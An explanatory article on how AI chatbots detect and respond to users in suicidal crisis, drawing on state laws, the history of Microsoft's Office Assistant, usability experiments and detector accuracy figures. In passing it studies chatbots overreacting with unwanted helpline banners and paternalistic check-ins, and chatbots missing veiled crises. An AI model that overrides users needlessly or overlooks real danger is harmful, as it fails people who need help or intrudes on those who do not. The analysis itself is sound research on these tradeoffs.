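# How AI chatbots should check in on users in crisis: lessons from intrusive software assistants

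## What a crisis check-in is and what chatbots do today

A crisis check-in is an unrequested question or offer of help that a chatbot sends because it has detected a possible risk to its user, most often of suicide or self-harm. The best-known chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom ask it everyday questions and don't expect it to ask about their safety. Designers of office software faced a milder form of this problem in the 1990s, when they built assistants that offered unrequested help. Much of the evidence on unwanted help comes from those products and from later research on interruptions, alarms and warnings.

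A crisis is a period when distress overwhelms a person's ability to cope, often with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a public health definition like this one instead of a clinical one because it is close to the language people use about themselves. But this definition is harder for a designer to apply, because no diagnosis or test score marks the start of a crisis and a chatbot has little to go on except what the user types.

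A chatbot that gives a helpline number when a user asks for one is answering a question, not checking in. A break reminder that every user sees after three hours is not a check-in either, because it responds to elapsed time rather than a sign of risk. This distinction matters below because some laws require both check-ins and break reminders.

### From a changed tone to an alert

The gentlest way for a chatbot to respond to signs of risk is to change its tone, becoming slower and more careful. The user may not notice. Asking directly about thoughts of suicide is more forceful because it brings the subject into the open, but unlike a change of tone, it lets the user correct a mistaken guess. A chatbot can also show a helpline card, a panel in the conversation with a phone number or link, which the user can scroll past. A more intrusive option is a screen that the user must dismiss before typing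 again.

The next responses take some control away from the user. In safety routing, the company switches a sensitive conversation to a different model without the user choosing it. OpenAI began doing this in September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Ending the chat leaves the person without the chatbot they were talking to. An alert to another person involves someone outside the conversation, and nobody can recall it once it is sent.

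This ordering is rough. Safety routing can be less noticeable than a helpline card but override more of the user's choices, so a response's force and visibility need separate attention.

ChatGPT uses most of the range. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes training the model to notice distress, calm the conversation, and encourage people to contact helplines, emergency services, professionals or people they trust. ChatGPT can show a panel headed "Help is available" with details of 988, the US suicide and crisis line. It refuses to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and shows local crisis resources instead, and it sometimes suggests a break after long use. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if there are signs of acute distress, and adults can now nominate a Trusted Contact who may receive a similar alert. The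 measures listed in that document do not include ending the chat or showing a screen that the user must dismiss.

### How many people, and why they come

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the most widely cited estimate of scale: about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Ajmani and colleagues combine this with an estimated 800 million weekly users, which works out to roughly 1.2 million people a week. Any detector also has to scan the conversations of the nearly 799 million other users, who show no such explicit signs.

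OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure includes hints, whereas the 0.15% figure for users leaves out people who only hint. Neither figure includes people who are at risk but type nothing about it. OpenAI called its analysis initial and warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved. A year later, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) still cited the 0.15% figure and noted that even this small share is a large number of people on a platform of ChatGPT's size.

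A chatbot is anonymous, available at any hour, and already on many people's phones, so someone in crisis can use it without looking for a mental health service. Human help is often hard to get, and people who gave written testimony to Ajmani and colleagues cited lack of access to professionals as well as fear of burdening others. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults, most of whom were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason respondents gave for using AI was that they did not want to be a burden. Lack of access therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Both studies recruited people who had already used AI for support, so their results cannot show how common this use is among everyone in distress. They do complicate the standard response of showing a helpline card, because the card refers people to a human when some may have opened the chatbot to avoid burdening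 one.

### What the law requires

Two American states have made part of this compulsory. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. Under the protocol, users who express suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) or self-harm must receive a notification referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites. From July 1, 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

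New York's law, in force since November 2025, focuses more on detection. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), operators of AI companions must have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and that refers the user to 988 or another crisis service when it detects them. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that it is unclear what counts as reasonable beyond the referral. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, and operators have no duty to report.

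Which chatbots these laws cover depends on how they define a companion. California's definition covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Because the definition is based mainly on what a system can do, a general-purpose assistant could well qualify even if its maker never sold it as a companion, though this is arguable. Both states require any chatbot that qualifies to provide at least a helpline referral.

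The timed reminders are a separate duty. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires that users of every age be told they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The statute does not define when one interaction ends and another begins, so it is unclear whether the three-hour count restarts when a user leaves for an hour and returns. California's three-hour notice under SB 243 applies only to users the operator knows to be minors, and it must also remind them to take a break.

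In September 2026 California went further for children with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things from July 1, 2027. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided the notice does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a direct connection to 988 or an equivalent helpline. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm,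 but under the enacted text an operator that gives the helpline connection does not have to tell a parent at that stage. It must do so later, where practicable, if it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot.

Adam's Law also sets default limits of one hour per continuous session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. It makes no exception for a child who reaches the one-hour limit during a conversation about suicide. The law replaces SB 243's three-hour reminder with usage reminders and a notice, repeated "periodically", that the child is talking to an AI system, but these requirements don't begin until July 2027. It sets no separate date for removing the three-hour reminder. If the removal takes effect on January 1, 2027, as most California bills signed this year will, neither act will require a timed break reminder for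 minors during the first half of that year.

Other states are following. Georgia's legislature has passed *Senate Bill 540*, which would require operators to adopt a protocol for responding to suicidal ideation or self-harm.

### Speaking when unwanted, staying silent when needed

A chatbot that monitors for risk can interrupt users when it should not. The cause is often a false positive, in which the chatbot flags someone who is not at risk. A novelist drafting a bleak scene or a nurse asking about warning signs might trigger one. A single unneeded interruption does little harm, but repeated ones can lead to alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts unread after receiving many unhelpful ones. A user who has dismissed a dozen helpline cards may also dismiss one they need. Researchers know alert fatigue mainly from clinics.

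A check-in can also be unwelcome when the chatbot has correctly detected a crisis. Someone who is thinking about suicide may want to talk without being questioned, moved to another model or reported to a relative. Doing these things anyway is paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. Many people accept some paternalism when a life is in danger. It is harder to decide how much they should accept when the probability of danger is low, and better detection would not settle that question. Experts also don't always agree on the right reply. OpenAI found that clinicians judging ChatGPT's responses to conversations about suicide, other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

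The opposite failure is not checking in when the person needs it. Ajmani and colleagues recount a test by other researchers in which GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, answered a thinly veiled expression of suicidal thoughts as an ordinary factual request. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier (the program that sorts messages by risk) underestimated how serious it was. OpenAI was describing blocking, not check-ins, but a check-in that depends on a similar estimate of severity can fail in the same way.

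Designers can trade missed crises against false alarms by changing the threshold at which the system reacts. OpenAI describes this as a choice between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags. It accepts some false positives to get useful recall. State laws also encourage operators to favor recall. New York can fine an operator whose companion chatbot lacks a protocol for detecting risk, and California will count the referrals each operator issues, but neither state penalizes needless referrals or checks whether anyone used the hotline number.

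Better use of context might reduce both errors. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) sets the goal of connecting signs of risk across a conversation "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". The company now has a model write safety summaries, short notes on earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later chats. In internal tests built from difficult cases, safe responses on suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday chats with and without the summaries. This is somewhat reassuring about the quality of ordinary answers, but it does not measure how often ChatGPT offers a helpline to someone who is not at risk.

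## Why users rejected the Microsoft Office Assistant

The best-known failure of unrequested help is the Office Assistant, an animated character that Microsoft built into Office 97. By default it was a paper clip with eyes, officially named Clippit, though almost everyone called it Clippy. It offered tips while people worked and popped up to offer help when someone began a letter. The research behind the Assistant dealt with interruption in some detail, but Microsoft left most of that part out of the product. Its failure therefore doesn't by itself show that software should never interrupt.

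### The Lumière prototype

By the early 1990s Office had more commands than most people could find. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that customers often wrote in to ask for features the programs already had. Most offices had a "guru", a colleague who had mastered the software and could tell others what to do. Sinofsky's team wanted to build that kind of help into the product.

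Microsoft Research had begun working on a similar problem in 1993, in a project called Lumière. Before building anything, the researchers studied how a human expert decides when and how to help. *The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Volunteers worked through tasks in Excel, believing that an experimental help system was following their work. An expert in another room was actually watching a copy of their screen and typing advice, which appeared on a second monitor.

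The experts in the Excel study could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and wrong guesses caused serious problems. Users took the advice seriously even though they knew the system was experimental. When they tried the features it mentioned, the expert would take this as a sign that the guess had been right and give more advice of the same kind. With practice the experts spoke up less, phrased their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...") and broke it into small steps. A chatbot could fall into the same loop if it treated a user's willingness to answer a question about suicide as proof that the question was needed, though the Excel study can't show how often that would happen.

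The prototype that followed estimated the probability of each problem the user might need help with, about 40 in the Excel version, and separately the probability that the user would want to hear about it right then. Both estimates came from a Bayesian model, which revises its probabilities as evidence arrives. The evidence included searching through several menus, undoing a recent action and pausing suddenly. A person who pauses may be stuck or may have been distracted by something unrelated, and the model allowed for both. It gave older actions less weight than recent ones.

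The estimates need to be separate because someone can plainly need help and still not want to be interrupted. A crisis check-in involves the same two unknowns, but when a life is at risk, a user's wish to be left alone may not be enough reason to hold back.

When the second probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with the suggested help, and the user could keep typing. If the user ignored it, "Sorry for the Bother..." appeared in its title bar and the window closed by itself. The system then withheld the offer until its estimate of the most likely topics changed. Each window also had a "volume control", a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more" that moved the threshold. Horvitz later proposed a formula for setting such a threshold. The prototype could also stay silent during a session and recommend reading at the end.

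In *Lumiere Project*, an account of the work on his website, Horvitz says the researchers believed such intrusions should be careful, conservative and expressly approved by the user. He says the designs for reducing disruption "showed promise", but gives no figures from users. The slider and the apology are sensible ideas, but no evidence cited here shows that they work.

### What Microsoft shipped

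The Office Assistant modeled far more possible goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but it used much less information about the user. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it kept no lasting profile of the user, did not consider the user's skill and looked only at the last few actions. It also did not use the estimate of whether the user wanted help. The Bayesian part ran only when someone asked a question or clicked for assistance.

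The unrequested tips came from a simpler set of rules that the Office team added. Horvitz writes that when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried the tips would distract people. They hoped later versions would use the Bayesian method to decide when to offer tips, and would show them in windows that users did not have to dismiss.

The Assistant's best-known rule was one of its crudest. If a user opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Sinofsky calls this "really the mistake". The team had thought it acceptable because Word already showed a yellow bar advertising the same feature. Users who accepted the offer got a complicated series of screens with options that mostly went unused.

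Sinofsky disputes the researchers' account. He says the artificial intelligence of the time was inadequate for a product with so many commands, and he was hurt when the researcher behind it told *The Economist* that Office had used too little of the technology. The dispute is hard to settle because Microsoft never released the full Lumière design to millions of people. But Microsoft could have improved the letter tip without advanced inference. Lumière's rule against repeating an offer would have prevented at least the immediate repeats, and a slider would have let annoyed users reduce the tips without switching the character off.

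In April 2001 Microsoft (2001) announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, which went on sale that May. A product manager said the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary. But *Clippy and User Experience* (Kennedy, 2004) reports that Chris Pratley, another Microsoft manager, wrote that the support of half of users was not enough when many of the others strongly disliked it. Microsoft also used this dislike in its advertising. WNYC Studios' *Mr. Clippy* (2001) played complaints from a website that Microsoft had sponsored to promote Office XP, so some of the public record of hostility is marketing.

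The change in 2001 was smaller than the publicity suggested. According to a column published by Microsoft (2011), it changed the default state of a single checkbox, so that the Assistant was off unless users turned it on. Users had always been able to turn the Assistant off, and they could still turn it back on until Office 2007 removed it. According to the column, the default determines how satisfied most users are because few people ever change it. If that holds for chatbots, a setting that limits check-ins will do little for users who never open the settings page.

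### Competing explanations

People have blamed the Assistant's failure on its appearance, manners, repetitiveness, poor advice and the mere fact that it spoke without being asked. Luke Swartz examined several of these together in his Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*. He found that an assistant's appearance, its behavior and the labels attached to it could all affect how users responded, whether the system supplied the labels or users already had them in mind. The effects also depended on one another, particularly on the labels, which makes a single cause unlikely.

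People complained about the characters' appearance even before the release. The Atlantic's *Even Early Focus Groups Hated Clippy* (2015) quotes Roz Ho, a former Microsoft executive, who recalled that the focus group results were "kind of negative" and that most of the women thought the characters looked too male and were leering at them. The 11 or 12 men in the conference room with Ho said they couldn't see it. Office shipped with ten male characters and two female ones. Sinofsky, however, remembers more praise in the tests than people would now believe. Both were recalling events from many years earlier, and both could be right, since Microsoft ran many tests in many countries. Ho describes a reaction to the characters' looks, not to the quality of their help.

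Users could also replace the paper clip with another character, which was enough to satisfy some of them. A former Microsoft employee, commenting on the Hardcore Software history, recalled visiting an investment bank whose chief information officer was furious about Clippy, seeing no use for it and resenting the extra computing resources it required. The support staff in the same office all had the Assistant running as a cat, a dolphin or a robot, and said they loved it. This is only one anecdote, but everyone there was using the same underlying software.

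The argument that users rejected the Assistant for its bad manners comes mainly from Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor whose research on how people treat computers had influenced its design. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, he suggests judging the Assistant as one would judge a person. A person who behaved as it did would be disliked. It offered help with a letter every time, however often the user had refused. When someone rephrased a question after an unhelpful answer, it gave the same answer again. It never learned anyone's name or preferences.

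In 1998 Microsoft asked Nass to show that Clippy could be improved. He built a version that asked "Was that helpful?" after each suggestion. If the user clicked "no", it said it was angry at Microsoft's help system and opened an email of complaint to a manager there, then urged the user to be tougher. Nass showed it to 25 people and reports that they loved it, although the advice was as poor as before. He describes no comparison group, and the reactions of 25 people meeting a joke for the first time can't show how they would feel after a month. The new version also let users say that the help was bad, which may have pleased them as much as having a common enemy did. The experiment is a little alarming for anyone designing a crisis check-in, because it made users like an assistant more without making it more useful.

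Later work suggests that the complaint about manners has lasted. Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent Failures*, analyzed 1,148 Clippy memes and found that many of the jokes were about its lack of "interpersonal intelligence". Memes made long after the product disappeared are better evidence of its reputation than of what annoyed people in 1997. But *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) reports similar objections to newer interfaces, such as those that embarrass users in public or express obviously false personal care. A chatbot that tells a stranger it is worried about them clearly risks the objection about false care.

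The Assistant's repetitiveness was partly a problem of manners, but it is easier to fix. Pratley described the Assistant as "optimized for first use", meaning that it was amusing once and tiresome afterward. Its poor advice was a separate problem. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a SIGCIS post by a historian of computing, argues that the Assistant recognized only a few situations and had little to offer in any of them, so nothing made up for the annoyance. The post adds that experienced users found it condescending.

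Another commenter on the Hardcore Software history concluded that tools of this kind should appear only on demand and never interrupt. But the SIGCIS post gives a counterexample, the red line under a misspelled word. Nobody asks for it, and it is often wrong about names, yet people leave it on because they can deal with it whenever they like. So people tolerate some unrequested help, but they may not tolerate an assistant that interrupts them. Clippy's failure doesn't answer that either, because its interruptions always came with repetition, weak advice and the paper clip.

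### Two experiments with a better assistant

*Be Quiet?*, a 2003 paper by Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko at the Georgia Institute of Technology, separated these causes by testing whether people would dislike unrequested suggestions even when the suggestions were good. The researchers gave 49 undergraduates a text editor with no menus or mouse, in which every command was a key combination. After a training video, each student had to make 25 pages of marked changes to a document. One group had a printed manual. A second had a reactive assistant, a talking face in the corner of the screen that answered spoken questions. The third had a proactive assistant, which answered questions and also volunteered suggestions.

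A hidden experimenter controlled both assistants, so the quality of the help did not depend on the technology of the day. The proactive assistant followed strict rules. It made a suggestion when a student was doing something the slow way, such as moving the cursor one character at a time to the start of a sentence, or when the next step was predictable, such as pasting after copying. It suggested only commands that the student had neither used nor asked about, and never suggested the same one twice. Only five commands qualified, so there were few interruptions.

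The three groups took about the same time, averaging 874 seconds with the proactive assistant, 869 with the reactive one and 805 with the manual. Students with the proactive assistant issued fewer commands (730, compared with 970 and 939 in the other two groups) and remembered slightly more of them afterward, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each group had about 16 people and times varied widely, so the study could have missed a real slowdown. The published figures are consistent with the proactive assistant making students anywhere from almost a minute and a half faster to more than three and a half minutes slower than the manual did.

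The students' opinions were clearer. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), the proactive group agreed that the assistant was worthwhile (1.8) and that its suggestions came at the right time (1.7). They tended to disagree that it was intrusive (6.7), distracting (7.4) or annoying (6.5), and the reactive group gave nearly identical answers to those three items. In interviews, 12 of the 15 students with the proactive assistant liked the unrequested suggestions. One said the assistant had told them "the next thing on my mind".

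All of the students interviewed knew Clippy, and most disliked it. One compared it to a stalker. Only 4 of the 18 students in the reactive group, who had not received any suggestions, reacted positively when asked whether they would have wanted them. Xiao and colleagues suspect that memories of Clippy explain this reluctance. Students who did receive suggestions were much more favorable. A company that asked users who had never received a check-in whether they wanted one might get a similarly misleading "no".

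In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) examined how good an assistant has to be. They gave 51 undergraduates a similar editor and divided them into five groups. One group had a competent assistant. Two had assistants that answered questions incorrectly, 40% of the time in one group and 50% in the other. A fourth group got correct answers, but half of the assistant's unrequested suggestions were irrelevant. The fifth had the competent assistant plus a help screen.

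Wrong answers lowered students' ratings much more than irrelevant suggestions did. On a seven-point scale where higher was better, students rated the usefulness of the competent assistant's answers at 6.4, but only 4.6 when half the answers were wrong. Students who got irrelevant suggestions rated the suggestions at 4.2, against 4.6 in the competent group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of them said outright in interviews that the suggestions were unhelpful, and one thought that "the usefulness far exceeded the occasional annoyance". Xiao and colleagues conclude that people forgive errors in unrequested suggestions more readily because they do not expect such suggestions always to be right. But with about ten students in each group, the experiment could only have detected a large effect.

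This seems to contradict the Lumière study, in which bad advice sent people down the wrong path, probably because the two studies involved different kinds of advice. The Georgia Tech assistant always named one action and one key combination, so a student deleting a line could tell at once that a tip about moving the cursor was irrelevant. In the Lumière study, experts guessed at a person's whole purpose in using Excel, and their wrong guesses were plausible enough to follow. A question about suicidal thoughts is more like the experts' advice, because it suggests what might be going on in someone's life, and the person may not be able to dismiss it right away.

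Good suggestions did not please everyone either. Of the 31 students in three groups that received only relevant suggestions, nine still thought some were irrelevant, most often because they arrived too late or in the middle of a task. Four students who received only competent suggestions called the assistant's behavior interfering or annoying, and one objected that the user was supposed to be in control. The group that also had a help screen worked most efficiently, averaging 519 keystrokes, compared with 843 to 972 in the other groups. Three of its ten members relied only on the assistant, three only on the screen and four on both. Xiao and colleagues attribute the group's efficiency to this freedom to choose how to get help.

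The experiments make it hard to defend a general rule against interrupting users. The proactive assistant interrupted people who had good reason to dislike the idea, and most of them were glad it did. Unlike Clippy, it was accurate, interrupted at a useful moment and never repeated itself. Several students in the second study also said they could ignore a voice, whereas Clippy's text box got in the way until they dealt with it. The experiments don't show which of these differences mattered most, because the researchers varied only the accuracy.

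### From a text editor to a person in distress

None of these experiments involved people in crisis, whose situation is very different. The students took part for course credit and used the assistant in a single session, so the experiments could not show how users would react to a hundredth suggestion. The students had a task they wanted to finish, and the assistant was only meant to help with it, whereas a person in crisis may not have decided whether they want help. Accepting a suggested keyboard shortcut also reveals nothing about the user, while an honest answer to a question about suicide might trigger an alert that the user can't cancel.

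Being watched may also matter more with a crisis check-in than it did with the Office Assistant. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment by Rickenberg and Reeves (2000) in which people made more mistakes and felt more anxious when an on-screen character monitored them than when it ignored them. A user who receives a check-in learns that their messages have been monitored for signs of danger.

Mistakes would also do more harm when the user is in crisis. In the 2004 study, students whose assistant gave wrong answers two times in five often blamed themselves, saying they had phrased the question badly or spoken too quietly. In a text editor this wastes a few seconds, but someone who already feels like a burden might take a clumsy reply as a sign that they had explained themselves badly, and stop trying.

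Every student was also struggling with an editor they had never seen before, so almost any suggestion had a fair chance of being useful. A chatbot looking for signs of suicidal planning is trying to find a very small share of its users. When it decides whether to speak, it has no hidden expert who already knows what the person is trying to do.

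## Estimating risk and counting false alarms

Without a hidden expert, a chatbot has to rely mainly on software to work out who may be at risk. Because so few people are at risk, even accurate software can flag more people wrongly than correctly.

### From messages to a risk estimate

Developers often start with a classifier fast enough to run on every message. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) describe the one in Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags messages that might concern suicide or self-harm. Slingshot tuned it to miss as few of these messages as possible, which causes more false alarms. A slower language model then rechecks the flagged messages to filter out harmless ones. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a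 banner with crisis resources.

A classifier can misjudge a message read on its own, because a request that looks ordinary may mean something else after earlier signs of distress. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sword Health system that gives the classifier every earlier turn along with the new message. When the classifier flags something, a second model checks whether the user is exaggerating, speaking in metaphor or describing a past event with no sign of current risk. The chatbot gets special instructions for its reply only if the second model confirms the danger.

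A person can then check what the software has flagged. In August 2025 OpenAI said that trained reviewers read conversations in which its systems had detected a plan to harm someone else, but it described no such step for self-harm. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has procedures for judging how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when a user or an outsider reports a concern. But human review is slow, and someone who mentions suicide may close the app before a reviewer opens the conversation, so a check-in during the chat usually has to rely on software alone.

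### What confuses the software

According to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, the classifier on Claude.ai flags fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts, and either can bring up a banner with helplines. Some false positives are therefore by design, such as when a novelist writing about suicide sees the banner.

Exaggeration and dark humor are harder because people in danger often use the same words. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) gives the example of a user exaggerating about homework, which its detector should recognize as hyperbole. But people also joke about thoughts they really have, so a rule that ignored jokes would miss some of these people. A student researching suicide rates and someone whose brother died by suicide will both use the word repeatedly, but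 the student is probably not at risk, while the bereaved person might be.

Many people in distress are not suicidal. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of a screening system on 250 posts from online mental health forums. The system flagged 90% of the posts from SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, but it also flagged about 23% of posts from forums the researchers counted as safe, such as those on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. The researchers labeled each post by its forum, so some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct.

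Indirect hints lead to the opposite mistake, a missed crisis. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four models, which detected an average of 37% of explicit crisis statements but only 14% of masked ones. The test had 17 scenarios and relied on provisional grades from another model, so the gap is more believable than the exact percentages. Slang makes hints even harder to detect. For *VEILED-SH* (2026), Tan, Chua and colleagues consulted practitioners who knew local expressions such as "sewer slide" for suicide, then collected 10,003 prompts, most of them from Singaporean sources. One Ash user had invented a private code of shapes and colors for different levels of risk. Ash's classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot itself interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

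Experts don't always agree on what an indirect message means. Tan and colleagues asked three clinicians and three peer-support workers to label the same 30 prompts for the writer's intent, the purpose of the message and the best response. On average, two people from the same group agreed on only about half of the labels that either had chosen. Part of that disagreement was about how to respond rather than how much danger there was, but no detector could match all six people. Varadarajan and colleagues cite research in which models handled suicide-related questions much as experts would when the risk was very high or very low, but not when it was in between.

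When risk builds over many turns, a system also has to detect it in time. In 264 risky conversations that Areias and colleagues simulated, the Sword Health system first detected danger at the same turn as psychologists 55% of the time. It was one turn late in 14% and at least two turns late in 21%. The psychologists also differed among themselves, placing the start of the risk more than one turn apart in about a quarter of the conversations that more than one of them judged risky.

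A detector that looks further back in a user's history has more evidence, but it can also repeat old mistakes. OpenAI scored the safety summaries that ChatGPT carries between chats at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in one of those summaries could make a harmless conversation look dangerous days later.

### A worked example

Suppose that a detector checks 1,000,000 user-weeks, each covering one person's activity over one week. At OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.15%, 1,500 of them involve someone at risk and 998,500 do not. The detector catches 90% of the user-weeks that involve risk (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the rest (its specificity).

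This detector flags 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are in fact at risk, is 1,350 divided by 11,335, or about 12%. In general, if the base rate is *b*, the sensitivity is *s* and the specificity is *c*:

positive predictive value = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

When *b* is tiny, the second part of the denominator is much larger than the first, because one percent of a very large group is far more people than 90% of a very small one.

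| Detector | At risk and flagged | Not at risk but flagged | Positive predictive value | At risk but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears 99% of others | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| Clears 99.9% of others | 1,350 | about 999 | 57% | 150 |
| Clears 99%, then human review | 1,215 | about 499 | 71% | 285 |

Clearing 99.9% of the people not at risk, instead of 99%, removes nine-tenths of the false alarms. Catching more of the people at risk would help much less. Even a detector that caught all 1,500 would have a positive predictive value of only 13% if it still cleared 99% of the rest.

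The last row assumes that human reviewers keep 90% of the true flags and remove 95% of the false ones. It has the highest positive predictive value of the three, but reviewers wrongly dismiss 135 people who are at risk, nearly doubling the number missed. Human review is also expensive. At 800 million weekly users, the detector would send reviewers about 9 million conversations a week. If each took five minutes, a company would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers.

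These numbers are illustrative. No company has published the 90% and 99% as measurements of its detector, and the base rate is itself a classifier's estimate. Such a rare risk is difficult to estimate because counting flags isn't enough. The detector in the example would flag 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

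Different classifiers can also produce different base rates from the same material. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three AI models classified each of 3,000 items as containing a crisis or not. Their classifications agreed on about 93% of the items, but the models flagged 16.2%, 12.0% and 10.7% of all items. The positive predictive value in the first row would fall from 12% to about 6% if the true base rate for ChatGPT were half of OpenAI's estimate, and rise to about 21% if it were double.

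The example also counts each person once a week, whereas many classifiers check every message. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless messages. If the mistakes were independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster, so a crime writer might get several in an afternoon while most people would never get any.

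### How accurate real detectors are

OpenAI and Anthropic have published many figures on suicide and self-harm, but most of them measure the quality of the chatbot's replies. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built such tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The rates also do not separate detection from wording, since a model could recognize a crisis but reply clumsily, or reply kindly without recognizing the crisis.

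In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude models did much worse in long conversations than on single messages. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. The figures for an earlier model, Opus 4.1, were 97.2% and 56%, so a test on single messages alone would have made the two look almost equal. Opus 4.5 also refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, but that figure leaves out false alarms from the separate classifier, which can put a helpline banner on the screen even when Claude answers normally.

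Most tests of detectors come from companies that sell health products. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter made by Verily, the company where most of them work. They used 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis such as suicide, abuse or psychosis. The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and cleared 99.2% of the rest. On 794 human-written messages from another dataset, it caught 98.2% of the crisis messages but cleared only 85.9% of the rest.

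The drop probably reflects how hard it was to tell the harmless messages from dangerous ones. In Verily's own dataset, the harmless messages were about things like booking appointments and insurance bills, and 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. The other dataset focused on suicide and self-harm, so even its harmless messages were more likely to resemble dangerous ones. At a base rate of 0.15%, the filter would have a positive predictive value of about 16% if it were as accurate as on the first dataset, and about 1% if it were as accurate as on the second. Nelson and colleagues made similar projections for base rates between 0.5% and 5%, and concluded that even the best filters would raise too many false alarms to run without human oversight.

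They also tested a moderation model that OpenAI offers to outside developers. On Verily's messages, it cleared 99.9% of the harmless ones but caught only 42% of the crises. This is partly because OpenAI didn't design it to detect problems such as neglect, but even among messages about suicide it caught only about 68%. On the other dataset, it caught 88% of the crises and cleared 90% of the harmless messages. ChatGPT may well use a different system, so these figures may not reflect its accuracy.

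The Sword Health system reads whole conversations. In a test on 400 simulated ones, it caught 92% of those that psychologists considered risky and cleared 85% of the safe ones. Every false alarm concerned harm to other people rather than self-harm. That is encouraging, but the test included only 136 safe conversations. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of safe conversations for self-harm could still produce no false alarms in 136, and at ChatGPT's base rate only about 6% of its alerts would be correct.

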